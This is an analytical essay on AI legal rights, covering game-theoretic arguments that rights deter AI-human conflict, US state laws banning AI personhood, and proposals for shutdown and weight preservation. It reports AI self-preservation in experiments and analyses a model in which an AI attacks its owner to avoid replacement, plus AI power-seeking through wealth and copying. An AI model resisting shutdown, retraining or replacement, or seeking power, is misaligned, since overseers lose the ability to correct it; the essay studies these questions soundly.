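Some opponents fear that campaigns for AI rights will begin before AI systems have any protections. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, worries in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that many people will come to believe AI systems are conscious and then campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship. He sees no evidence that existing systems are conscious, but he expected that within two or three years developers could make systems seem conscious by combining a long memory, a consistent personality and claims to have feelings. Nobody can observe another being's experience directly, so it would be hard to refute people who said their AI was suffering.

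Suleyman considers even research on model welfare premature and dangerous. But if belief in AI consciousness leads to both welfare measures and demands for rights, refusing the measures will do little to stop the demands unless the measures also strengthen the belief. They might, since interviewing a model about its retirement suggests that the model is conscious. He would rather prevent the belief from forming, by having companies build systems that do not claim to suffer or to want independence.

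Others oppose AI rights because people may need to switch AI systems off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that AI systems already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would mean people were not allowed to shut them down. Brakel quotes Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, who calls granting rights to robots the "dumbest thing we have ever done" and thinks humanity would probably not survive it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that companies with no humans behind them could lobby politicians and sue people. These objections mostly concern power, and they would still apply if an AI system were conscious.

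The public is on their side for now. In the June 2026 poll by Noble Predictive Insights and the news site Center Square, only 11% of voters were open to eventual rights or personhood for advanced systems. The answer may depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for *sentient* AI, and about a fifth believed that some systems were already sentient. Many people may therefore oppose AI rights because they think AI systems feel nothing, a belief that Suleyman expects to weaken. The poll is also a better guide to what legislators will do than to what judges would do after a first grant of rights, because American companies won most of their constitutional rights in court without public demand.

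The United Foundation for AI Rights, which a Texas businessman set up with a chatbot called Maya, takes the other side. It compares its cause with women's suffrage. This comparison assumes that AI systems have feelings, which people dispute, whereas opponents of women's suffrage knew that women had thoughts and feelings and argued that these did not entitle them to vote.

### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

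Salib and Goldstein argue that people should give capable AI systems private-law rights, whether or not the systems are conscious, because doing so would make humans safer.

They imagine an AI system about as capable as people are, with goals that differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner would gain by replacing it with a more obedient system, and the AI would gain by preventing that. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. In their illustrative numbers, each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

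Suppose the law gives an AI a welfare protection, such as a right not to be deleted. Its owner can still make it work almost all the time for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI obeys | AI 1,500; humans 3,500 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans exploit the AI, it gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. If it obeys, humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, so the two stay at peace, though humans exploit the AI.

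Salib and Goldstein think this peace is fragile. The protection transfers 1,500 to the AI from the 5,000 that humans would have gained by attacking it unopposed. The AI needs more than 1,000, or it will attack. Humans need to keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, in which case the AI does best by attacking them. Both conditions can hold only if the gain from an unopposed attack is above 4,000. If such an attack did slightly more damage, leaving the winner with 3,999, no welfare protection of any size would keep the peace.

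In the table, humans are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could raise its payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking. So in this model, a welfare protection that grew into greater freedom, without any right to trade, would make people less safe. The AI also has reason to doubt that the protection will last, because it leaves humans worse off. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they may prefer to attack while they can still win.

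Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 bargains are worth 5,001 to each, more than a surprise attack would bring. An AI can rely on a bargain only if a court will enforce it, so Salib and Goldstein propose a right to make contracts, along with rights to own property and to sue for injury.

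Salib and Goldstein's sum treats a gain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. They say in a footnote that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but in some cases no number of bargains would be enough. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Larger gains from each bargain would solve the problem, so the argument depends on how much people will have to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect that an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them, much as a busy lawyer pays someone else to prepare her tax return. They accept that this could fail if the AI is short of something that people also need to live, such as energy.

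They would deny AI systems some rights. An AI with a right to improve itself could quickly become so strong that humans would no longer keep their other promises to it. AI systems with a right to reproduce could soon outnumber people. Broad privacy rights would let them develop new abilities in secret, and uncertainty about an opponent's strength is a common cause of war.

They make "no strong prediction" about political rights. They note that a government could tax away everything AI systems earned if those systems had no vote. But American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote in most elections, and governments rarely tax either group that heavily, because they would lose the benefits of trade. This protection lasts only while the trade seems worth having. Asian immigrants in California could also make contracts, but legislators still took away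 their right to buy farmland. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise suggests that AI systems might ask for the vote if they came to distrust a government's promises about future taxes, since in that theory only the vote makes such promises believable.

### If the first grant is a protection from harm

Suppose a legislature forbade people to delete advanced AI systems without good reason or to cause them needless distress, on the grounds that these systems may have interests that matter. The same rationale would apply to retraining that changes a model's goals, to experiments on models, and to building systems that are likely to suffer. It would not support a right to vote, just as a pig's interest in avoiding pain does not.

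Partial protections could lead towards AI systems owning property. Anthropic says it is exploring ways to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests", which would matter more if evidence grew that models have experiences. One such means could be a small budget. That would go further than cruelty laws, which have never given animals property. People can look after a cow's interests without asking her what to buy, whereas a language model can answer questions about how to spend its budget.

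Under a law like this, prosecutors would probably bring the cases, and advocacy groups would ask for stricter rules. Few people would profit. Developers would bear the costs, as farmers do with animal welfare rules, though a company that already had such a policy might want its competitors to pay for one too. The most committed supporters might be users. Brakel describes a campaign in early 2026 to save GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in which some people argued that replacing it violated its rights. As with animals, the most likely result is more protections of the same type, which give way when they become expensive.

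Of the further rights AI systems might gain, a right to keep running worries Bengio most. A ban on needless deletion raises the question of whether models should have that right, because a model that nobody ever runs again may be no better off than a deleted one. But lawmakers could protect models from deletion without limiting shutdown, because people can switch a dangerous model off at once and still keep its weights.

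### If the first grant is a right to own and contract

A right to make contracts would lead quickly to other private-law rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts are useless to an AI that cannot keep what it earns, and that an offer from someone who may freely destroy the AI is closer to a threat. They add that enforcing a contract requires a fair hearing in court. These links are stronger than most consistency arguments because each right needs the next to work. This dependence does not extend beyond private law, since two parties can trade even if neither can vote.

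The rights that Salib and Goldstein would refuse are harder to separate from those they would grant. An AI that can buy computing time can buy what it needs to improve itself or run more copies. They would therefore attach duties to the granted rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, limits on spending for weapons or political influence, and reports to regulators. An AI with money could hire lawyers and challenge those duties in its own name.

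The lawyers could draw on the history of corporations. Ehrett describes a lawsuit by the family of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that simulates characters. The company argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. The company's argument resembles the reasoning in *Bellotti*, where the Supreme Court protected corporate speech for its value to listeners. That reasoning could also cover a speaker with no human members.

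Ehrett also quotes Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, who has asked whether a sentient AI might have a right to free speech and a right against unreasonable searches. American companies have had some protection against such searches since 1906. If courts extended that protection to AI systems, the systems would gain some of the privacy that Salib and Goldstein want to withhold.

American law also offers a way to keep AI systems out of elections. *Citizens United* prevents Congress from limiting what companies spend on political speech, but a separate law bars most foreigners from spending on elections. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2012 without giving reasons, after a lower court had relied partly on *Foley* and *Ambach*, the cases about non-citizen police and teachers. If judges agreed that AI systems were also outside the political community, Congress could bar them from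 spending on elections too.

AI companies would have reason to oppose a right for AI systems to keep their earnings, because the companies now own everything their models earn. Railway owners, however, paid for lawsuits that increased the railways' rights. But an AI system that kept its earnings could soon pay for its own campaign for further rights, and so could the people who did business with it. Tocqueville expected each extension of the vote to strengthen those who wanted the next one, and money could have a similar effect. If a legislature then wanted to take the right back, the AI system would have more money to oppose it than when the right was granted.

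Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that rights granted early to AI systems could be hard to undo, because the systems would become part of everyday economic life. They doubt this would matter in an emergency. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, they expect that people would unite against it and override its rights, with fewer moral qualms because those rights existed for human safety. This is plausible after an obvious attack, but less reassuring if AI systems slowly accumulate wealth and influence, which might never cause an emergency.

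### If the first grant is a status for liability

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. Ehrett reports that many technologists objected and that the idea has not reappeared in later resolutions.

The rationale for such a status is that victims need someone to pay them. A defendant with no assets cannot pay, so a status designed to impose a duty would have to come with property or insurance. A defendant can also normally answer the case against it. But this rationale gives no reason to protect an AI for its own sake, and a legislature could meet the same need by requiring whoever operates an AI system to insure it, without creating a new legal person.

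Brakel also doubts that a fine would mean anything to an AI system. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system that can own property and make contracts has something to lose, so the law could deter it. If they are right, lawmakers who wanted liability to change an AI system's behaviour as well as compensate its victims would have to let the system keep and use money. The status would then become much like a right to own property and make contracts.

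Developers would profit most from this grant. Brakel describes how a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail if things went wrong. The developer could also pay the entity's lawyers. Ehrett expects developers to present themselves as custodians of AI persons, which cannot exist without the developers' hardware, and to gain political power by defending them. This grant might therefore attract the best-funded litigation, although it offers AI systems less for their own sake than the others do.

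Ships are evidence that partial legal status need not lead to fuller rights. Courts have held ships liable for centuries, and nobody has argued that a ship may speak freely or refuse a search. A shipowner can already go to court in his own name and would gain little if the ship had rights too. Most AI developers are in the same position, because they are companies with extensive rights of their own. Making an AI a separate legal person would help them mainly to avoid responsibility. We should therefore expect them to seek limits on damages and relief from regulation before anything that would benefit the AI.

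### How AI systems differ from earlier claimants

**Copying.** Brakel points out that someone can turn one AI system into thousands or millions of nearly identical ones overnight. A US House district has about 760,000 residents, so a company that ran a million copies with votes could decide any election there. This gives opponents of AI voting a reason to treat AI systems differently that does not depend on contempt for them. Copying also rules out a small first step, because a politician who gave the vote to a few AI systems could not be sure that their number would stay small. A party that expected the copies' support might still want to give them the vote, but its rivals would have strong reason to stop it.

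Outside elections, copying AI systems could help their rights spread. A million copies of a system could file lawsuits and publish arguments at very little cost, and judges would have to decide whether each copy was a separate claimant. Ehrett raises the same difficulty about assigning blame, since a chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres.

**Uncertain moral status.** People who think AI systems might suffer can argue for precautions that take little money or effort without proving that they do. Their opponents can ask for proof before agreeing to more burdensome measures. If the science stays unsettled, AI systems could remain at a low level of protection for a long time. New evidence could lead to stronger or weaker legal protections, whereas nobody expected research to show that women had no feelings. A right justified by usefulness or safety doesn't depend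 on whether AI systems can suffer, so it gives little support to a later claim that they deserve moral concern.

Happy the elephant needed people to notice her situation and describe it to judges. An AI system can find the inconsistency in a law, write the brief and answer objections itself, including in private conversations with millions of people who may already like it. This makes a consistency argument much more likely to reach an audience. But bad arguments by Happy's lawyers were not why judges denied her freedom, and Lucy Stone's eloquence did not win her the vote. If power matters more than argument, the outcome will depend more on whether AI systems can withhold work that people rely on or, as Salib and Goldstein fear, threaten people.

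Developers influence what their models ask for. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages Claude to regard the document's values as its own, and Suleyman wants companies to build systems that never say they suffer. A company could also train a model to demand rights that would benefit the company. A model's request is therefore weaker evidence of its interests than a person's would be, and opponents can fairly say so in court.

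The same doubt applies when a model asks for nothing. In 1869 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that many women's lack of complaint about their position proved little, because men had brought them up from childhood to believe they should submit. Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement, but the company retiring it had also trained it.

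## Can the law grant AI systems something and stop there?

A legislature that wants to limit AI systems' rights could forbid anyone to treat them as legal persons, grant them rights in some areas of life but not others, or give them a legal status that the state can later end. Several American states have tried the first. So far only scholars have worked out the other two.

### Laws against AI personhood

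In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Liebman recounts that she replaced it within days, apparently because humans are animals and corporations are arguably inanimate objects. The new version narrowed "animals" to "nonhuman animals" and exempted corporations. It became the country's first exclusion law, a statute that forbids recognising AI systems or other nonhumans as legal persons.

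By September 2026, legislators in 12 states had introduced such bills and four of the bills had become law, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay by the researchers Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola.

| State | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Defines "person" for use in state statutes |
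| Utah | Law, 2024 | Forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | Excludes AI and machines from the word "person" in the state code |
| Ohio, Missouri | Bills | Declare AI non-sentient; forbid personhood, marriage, property and company office |
| Wisconsin | Failed bill | Would have declared AI non-sentient and barred it from marrying or holding other rights |
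| Oklahoma | Bill, passed by the House in March 2026 | Would deny AI personhood |
| Kentucky | Proposal, September 2026 | Would deny AI personhood and stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability |

Two of the four laws that Alexander and Caviola describe as bans on AI personhood are narrower than that. North Dakota's original bill would have forbidden personhood even for corporations and government bodies. Liebman points out that the legislature replaced that ban with a general definition for interpreting statutes. Tennessee's law, dated 28 April 2026 by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, also changes only a definition. Judges use such definitions to interpret existing statutes, but the legislature can adopt a different definition in a later statute.

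The bills in Ohio and Missouri go much further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". No AI could have "any form of legal personhood", and the state could not treat one as conscious or self-aware. Any attempt to hold an AI system liable would be void, and its owner or user would be responsible for the harm it caused. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* is nearly identical.

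### Why legislators want them

AI was an afterthought in the early laws. Nichols told a committee that farmers had raised the issue because they feared livestock would be given rights. When colleagues asked for examples of harm, she described an orangutan that had gained personhood abroad and kept it when it moved to Florida, and a planned Texas brothel that would give its robots workers' rights. Liebman calls such stories apocryphal. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, said he laughed when a constituent suggested the bill, but then learned that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. His law lists AI alongside weather, plants and atmospheric gases.

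Sponsors of the newer bills talk more about AI itself. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, relies on the Christian doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. The Tennessee House GOP, in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), presented the state's law as a response to machines taking over human roles. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports a similar concern about criminals.

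The worry about blame is reasonable, but a legislature can deal with it without deciding who is a person. California now bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. That law would protect an injured person today, when no court treats AI systems as persons.

Support for exclusion laws has also spread beyond one party. In Idaho and Utah, Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the laws and 5 against, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. But the Tennessee House passed its bill 93 to 2 and the Oklahoma House passed its own 94 to 2, margins too wide for a party-line vote, and the Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel. This agreement between the parties may do more than the statutes to keep AI systems from gaining rights. Similarly, agreement that only citizens should govern kept non-citizens from voting even while judges disagreed about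 which jobs to open to them.

### What an exclusion law can stop

An exclusion law mainly restrains state judges, which could matter because corporations and same-sex couples won many of their rights in court. In *Hobby Lobby*, a company won a religious exemption partly because a federal statute defined "person" to include corporations. A definition like Tennessee's would block the same argument for an AI under state law.

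Idaho's law would not block an argument under the federal Constitution, which a state legislature has no power to define. The railways won equal protection through the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment. Many states had written bans on same-sex marriage into their own constitutions, and the Supreme Court struck those bans down in *Obergefell* in 2015. Federal judges are unlikely to extend the amendment to AI systems soon, but if they did, it would override Idaho's law.

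An ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature either. Utah's law forbids the legislature itself from granting AI personhood, but a future majority could repeal the ban in the same bill that granted personhood. The law does make such a change more conspicuous, because legislators would have to vote openly to reverse the ban. They could not introduce AI personhood through a series of steps that each looked too small to fight over.

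Legislators can also grant rights without using the word "person". During the debate in Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy said the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to be functional without giving it the rights of a person. It is unclear whether Utah's law would allow a court to enforce such a right, because the law defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person but does not specify how many of these make up personhood. Under Kurki's Bundle Theory, there may be no exact number.

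Liebman concludes that these laws fit neither the Bundle Theory nor the older view that anything with legal rights or duties is a person. In his view, they show that personhood has no stable legal meaning and that people use the word to fight about who matters. He also objects to judges who tell animal advocates to take their claims to the legislature, because the legislators in Idaho and Utah seemed to know so little about the subject. This is a fair criticism of the hearings but a weaker argument for letting judges decide, since voters can at least replace a poorly informed legislator.

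In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project sued to overturn Utah's law, arguing among other things that the law breached the separation of powers. A trial judge dismissed the case that May without ruling on that argument, finding that the dispute was not one the court could decide.

### Embryos, corporations and AI

Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but treat human embryos as persons in their homicide laws. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, argues that this is inconsistent. Some people defend embryos' personhood because embryos have the potential to become persons. If potential is enough, an AI system that might one day share the relevant human characteristics would qualify too.

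Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, asked both sponsors this question. Nichols replied that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". Brooks said that AI might come to show human-like features but would still not be a person, whereas "pre-birth entities are persons".

These replies largely answer the argument from potential. The sponsors think embryos count because they are already human, not because of what they may become, and no AI is human. Kalantry recognises this and objects instead that if only humans are persons, corporations should not be persons either, yet both states' laws protect corporate personhood. Idaho senator Michelle Stennett had raised the same problem at a hearing, and Nichols answered only that the bill would leave corporations alone.

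The sponsors could have given a better answer by saying that humans are persons because of what they are, while corporations are persons only because that status is useful. That position is consistent, but it doesn't justify a complete ban on AI personhood. If usefulness is enough for a corporation, legislators need to show that a similar status for AI would not be useful. Kalantry tries to show this, opposing AI personhood for now because it could leave victims suing a system with no money while its developer escaped responsibility.

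### A ban with no expiry date

Alexander and Caviola do not think today's chatbots should be legal persons, but they object that broad bans on AI personhood settle questions nobody has studied properly, such as whether an AI agent with its own goals would behave better if a court could take away its money. They suggest narrower laws that forbid AI voting, AI marriage or AI access to the stock market. They also note that existing laws do not say whether an AI can run a corporation, so someone could try to give an AI much of the benefit of legal personhood by putting it in charge of one. The Ohio and Missouri bills would prevent this by barring AI systems from company office.

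*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, focuses on how the bills treat evidence. In a survey he cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years. A bill that declares AI non-conscious would read the same whether or not that was true, and none of the bills he examined has a procedure for finding out. Rost proposes a sunset clause, under which the ban would lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Failing that, he suggests requiring legislators to review the law if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed.

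Rost overstates the problem when he writes that these laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal them at any time. But legislators seldom return to a law that nobody influential is complaining about. Under a sunset clause, supporters of the ban would need a majority every ten years to renew it, whereas under the present laws its opponents need a majority to repeal it. Someone who fears gradual escalation would see the clause as a defect, since it guarantees the ban's opponents a new debate each decade.

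Rost also fears that an official declaration could discourage research. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, but by his account funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because the state bills do not affect research budgets.

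A declaration that AI systems are non-sentient could help their advocates later. In *Kerrigan*, Connecticut's statement that it did not condone homosexuality counted against the state. If good evidence of AI consciousness appeared, a lawyer could point to Ohio's declaration as proof that legislators had decided the matter without investigating it. A ban that gave a reason, such as the ease of copying AI systems, would be harder to attack this way.

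### Full rights in some areas, none in others

In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares five policies for dealing with an AI system that might be either a person or an ordinary machine. His example is a system with a 15% chance of deserving the same moral consideration as a human.

The law now grants AI systems no rights. Humans give up nothing under this arrangement, but if the systems are persons, owning them is morally equivalent to slavery and deleting them to murder.

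If AI systems that are probably just machines had full rights, a rescuer would have to save two of them and let one human die. They could also vote, reproduce and keep their affairs private, which would make a dangerous one much harder to stop.

Under **animal-like rights**, people would need a good reason to delete a system and could not abuse it for fun. This burdens humans little because they would sacrifice the systems whenever the burden grew, so it hardly reduces the moral risk.

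**Credence-weighted rights.** Each system would get 15% of a human's rights. A rescuer would save seven systems over one human, since 7 × 0.15 is 1.05, but would save one human over six systems. Each system might have 15% of a vote. But some rights do not divide sensibly. Suppose a man who cheats a human out of $100 has to pay $300. If he cheats one of these systems out of the same amount, he pays 15% of $300, or $45, and keeps $55.

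Under patchy rights, AI systems would have full rights in some areas and none in others. They might have free speech and protection from assault and murder, but no right to reproduce or to privacy. Officials could pause or modify them more easily than they could confine a human, but only through a formal process.

Schwitzgebel finds patchy rights, where the law grants some whole rights and withholds others, the most workable. Courts already know how to apply a whole right, so they wouldn't have to define a fraction of one. Legislators can also consider each right separately, granting those that pose little risk to humans and whose absence would badly hurt the system. By that test, he would more readily withhold voting and reproduction than speech. Property is harder, because a being that can own nothing depends entirely on others, while one that can own anything may become very powerful.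 He suggests capping wealth at a generous middle-class level.

An AI with patchy rights would be in a position similar to that of permanent residents, a status that has lasted for generations. But residents can usually become citizens, and the AI could not. If it really was a person, Schwitzgebel writes, it would be a second-class citizen in a highly oppressive system. If it was not, humans would have made serious sacrifices for nothing. He therefore advises against creating such AIs unless it is truly necessary.

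Some of the patches would also be hard to keep separate. Schwitzgebel treats speech as fairly safe, but American courts protect spending on political speech, and companies used that protection to enter election campaigns. A limit on each system's wealth would do little if one developer could run a million copies, each with middle-class wealth. Salib and Goldstein draw the boundary elsewhere and make property and contracts central to the rights they would grant. After the Civil War, Republicans separated civil rights from political rights, but that separation lasted only four years.

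His test for choosing rights also makes them unstable, because it weighs the possible harm to the system against the risk to humans, and both will change. If new research raised the estimated chance that a system was a person from 15% to 50%, the test would support more rights, and if research lowered it to 1%, the test would support fewer. That is a sensible way to respond to evidence, but a legislature that adopted the test could not promise to stop at the first set of rights.

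### Persons the state creates and persons it recognises

A third approach depends on what kind of person the law takes an AI to be. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish corporate persons from natural persons. A state creates a corporation by registering it and can dissolve it. A human being exists whether or not a state has issued a birth certificate, so the state only recognises that she is a person and may not cancel her basic rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, which they wrote earlier with Frédéric Pinard, classes rivers with legal standing as corporate persons. The legal person in that case is an organisation of people with duties towards the river, and a legislature can abolish the organisation without affecting the river itself.

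Alexander and Simon argue that if AI systems had only corporate personhood, the state's power to dissolve them would already be an off-switch. But history suggests that a legislature creating a status for AI systems should reserve the power to change it from the start, as states did with company charters after *Dartmouth College*. Dissolution would also end only the AI's legal powers, such as owning property or making contracts, and someone would still have to turn off the computer.

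Giving AI systems corporate status would not keep their rights to a minimum, since American companies have gained most of the constitutional rights that individuals have. But the state could still say that the status exists for the public's benefit and that the public no longer wants it.

### Switching off a natural person

Natural personhood is the harder case, and Yoshua Bengio's worry about shutdown is most pressing there. Alexander and Simon reply that even an AI with the fundamental rights of a natural person could be required to have an off-switch. They don't think existing language models qualify for natural personhood. A system would need to meet some or all of several criteria, including moral reasoning, a lasting identity, consciousness and the ability to keep promises.

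They start from the right they think such a system would most plausibly have, a right to continue existing. Deleting the system would violate that right, but switching it off while storing its weights and current state would not, because the system would still exist and could resume where it left off. They argue that a suspended AI experiences nothing and loses no future opportunities, whereas a human prisoner experiences her confinement and grows older.

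Suspension therefore restricts the system's liberty, and the law already restricts people's liberty to protect others. Officials can quarantine someone with a dangerous infection or commit someone whose mental illness makes them a threat. Courts that balance one right against another look for the least restrictive measure that will work. If suspending the system protects the public, a government would struggle to justify deleting it.

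The remaining question is procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and what the government needs. A reversible pause does the system little harm and delay might lead to deaths, so this test would favour switching the system off first and holding the hearing afterwards. Alexander and Simon imagine a trusted monitoring AI, not itself a person in law, that could suspend a system as soon as it showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended system could not attend, an agent it had chosen in advance would speak for it.

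The law would still forbid several things that an owner can do today:

- Nobody could permanently delete the system, except perhaps as punishment after a trial that met the standards for a death sentence. Countries without the death penalty might rule out even that.
- The government could not leave it switched off indefinitely without review. Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion.
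- Courts would examine compulsory retraining as strictly as the most serious medical treatment without consent.

Alexander and Simon add that such guarantees could make a capable system more willing to accept an off switch, since it would have less to lose if humans used it. Their argument resembles Salib and Goldstein's case for contracts, and it depends on the system believing humans will keep their word.

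Alexander and Simon make a good case that the law would let people switch an AI system off, but they are less reassuring about keeping it off. At each review, the government might have to prove that the danger remained and that no new technique could remove it. The precedents they cite include *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not go on confining a harmless man who could live safely outside a hospital. A similar ruling could get an AI system restarted if it had persuaded a judge that it was harmless. They concede that some risk would remain.

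Recognising AI systems as natural persons would also be a poor way to grant them only limited rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that recognition automatically brings rights such as freedom from slavery, freedom of conscience and free speech. A company could not own such a system or force it to work. Alexander and Simon set aside whether it could become a citizen, but a state that had accepted it as a person in the same sense as a human would need to identify a relevant difference to refuse it citizenship.

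### A duty to keep a retired model's weights

A state could require AI developers to keep the weights of every model they retire, as Anthropic has promised to do. This would be about as small a protection as a legislature could grant, and people could still switch the models off.

None of the four existing exclusion laws would clearly prevent such a requirement. The duty would fall on the developer, and the model would gain no rights, just as a ban on demolishing an old theatre gives the theatre no rights. The Ohio bill would affect the justification for the duty more than the duty itself. Officials there could not defend the duty by arguing that a model might be conscious, because under state law it would not be.

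Schwitzgebel's approach would easily support preserving AI systems, because preservation might matter greatly to a system that was a person, and storing a system costs far less than keeping it in use. The same approach might rule out a right to keep running, which would cost more and could be dangerous.

If a model had corporate personhood, the legislature could end the duty to preserve it at any time. That duty would not be enough for a model that was a natural person. Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's promise as proof that companies can afford to suspend models without deleting them, but they also require regular review of any suspension. A company that stored such a model's weights and never ran them again would therefore have done something close to killing a person.

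How far the duty could spread would depend heavily on the reason the legislature gave. It might say that models may have an interest in continuing to exist, and that this interest deserves protection. Or it might say that investigators need to examine a retired model if evidence later emerges that it caused harm.

| Next demand | If the reason is the model's own interest | If the reason is investigating harm |
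|---|---|---|
| Keep models that were never released | Supported, since they could have the same interest | Supported if they could have caused harm |
| Run old models from time to time | Supported, since endless storage may be little better than deletion | Supported only for tests |
| Forbid retraining that changes a model's goals | Arguably supported | Not supported if the developer keeps a copy of the original |
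| Let the model's representatives sue | Arguably supported | Not supported |
| Let developers delete the weights after 20 years | Opposed | Allowed once investigators no longer need them |

Advocates can reuse the first reason against every other threat to a model's existence. The second reason can also be extended, but to keeping more records, such as training data and logs, rather than to rights for the model. A careful drafter would put the second reason in the statute, as Justice Blackmun put his in the *Sugarman* opinion, state that developers owe the duty to the public, and let only the attorney general enforce it.

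Even this wording could not rule out later claims. Lucy Stone based her argument on her ownership of taxable land, not on the legislature's reasons for the property act. Advocates for AI systems could likewise point to particular models in storage, which would cost little to revive compared with training them again. The legislature could avoid this by letting developers destroy the weights after a fixed period, but then nobody could bring the models back if researchers later found that they had been persons.
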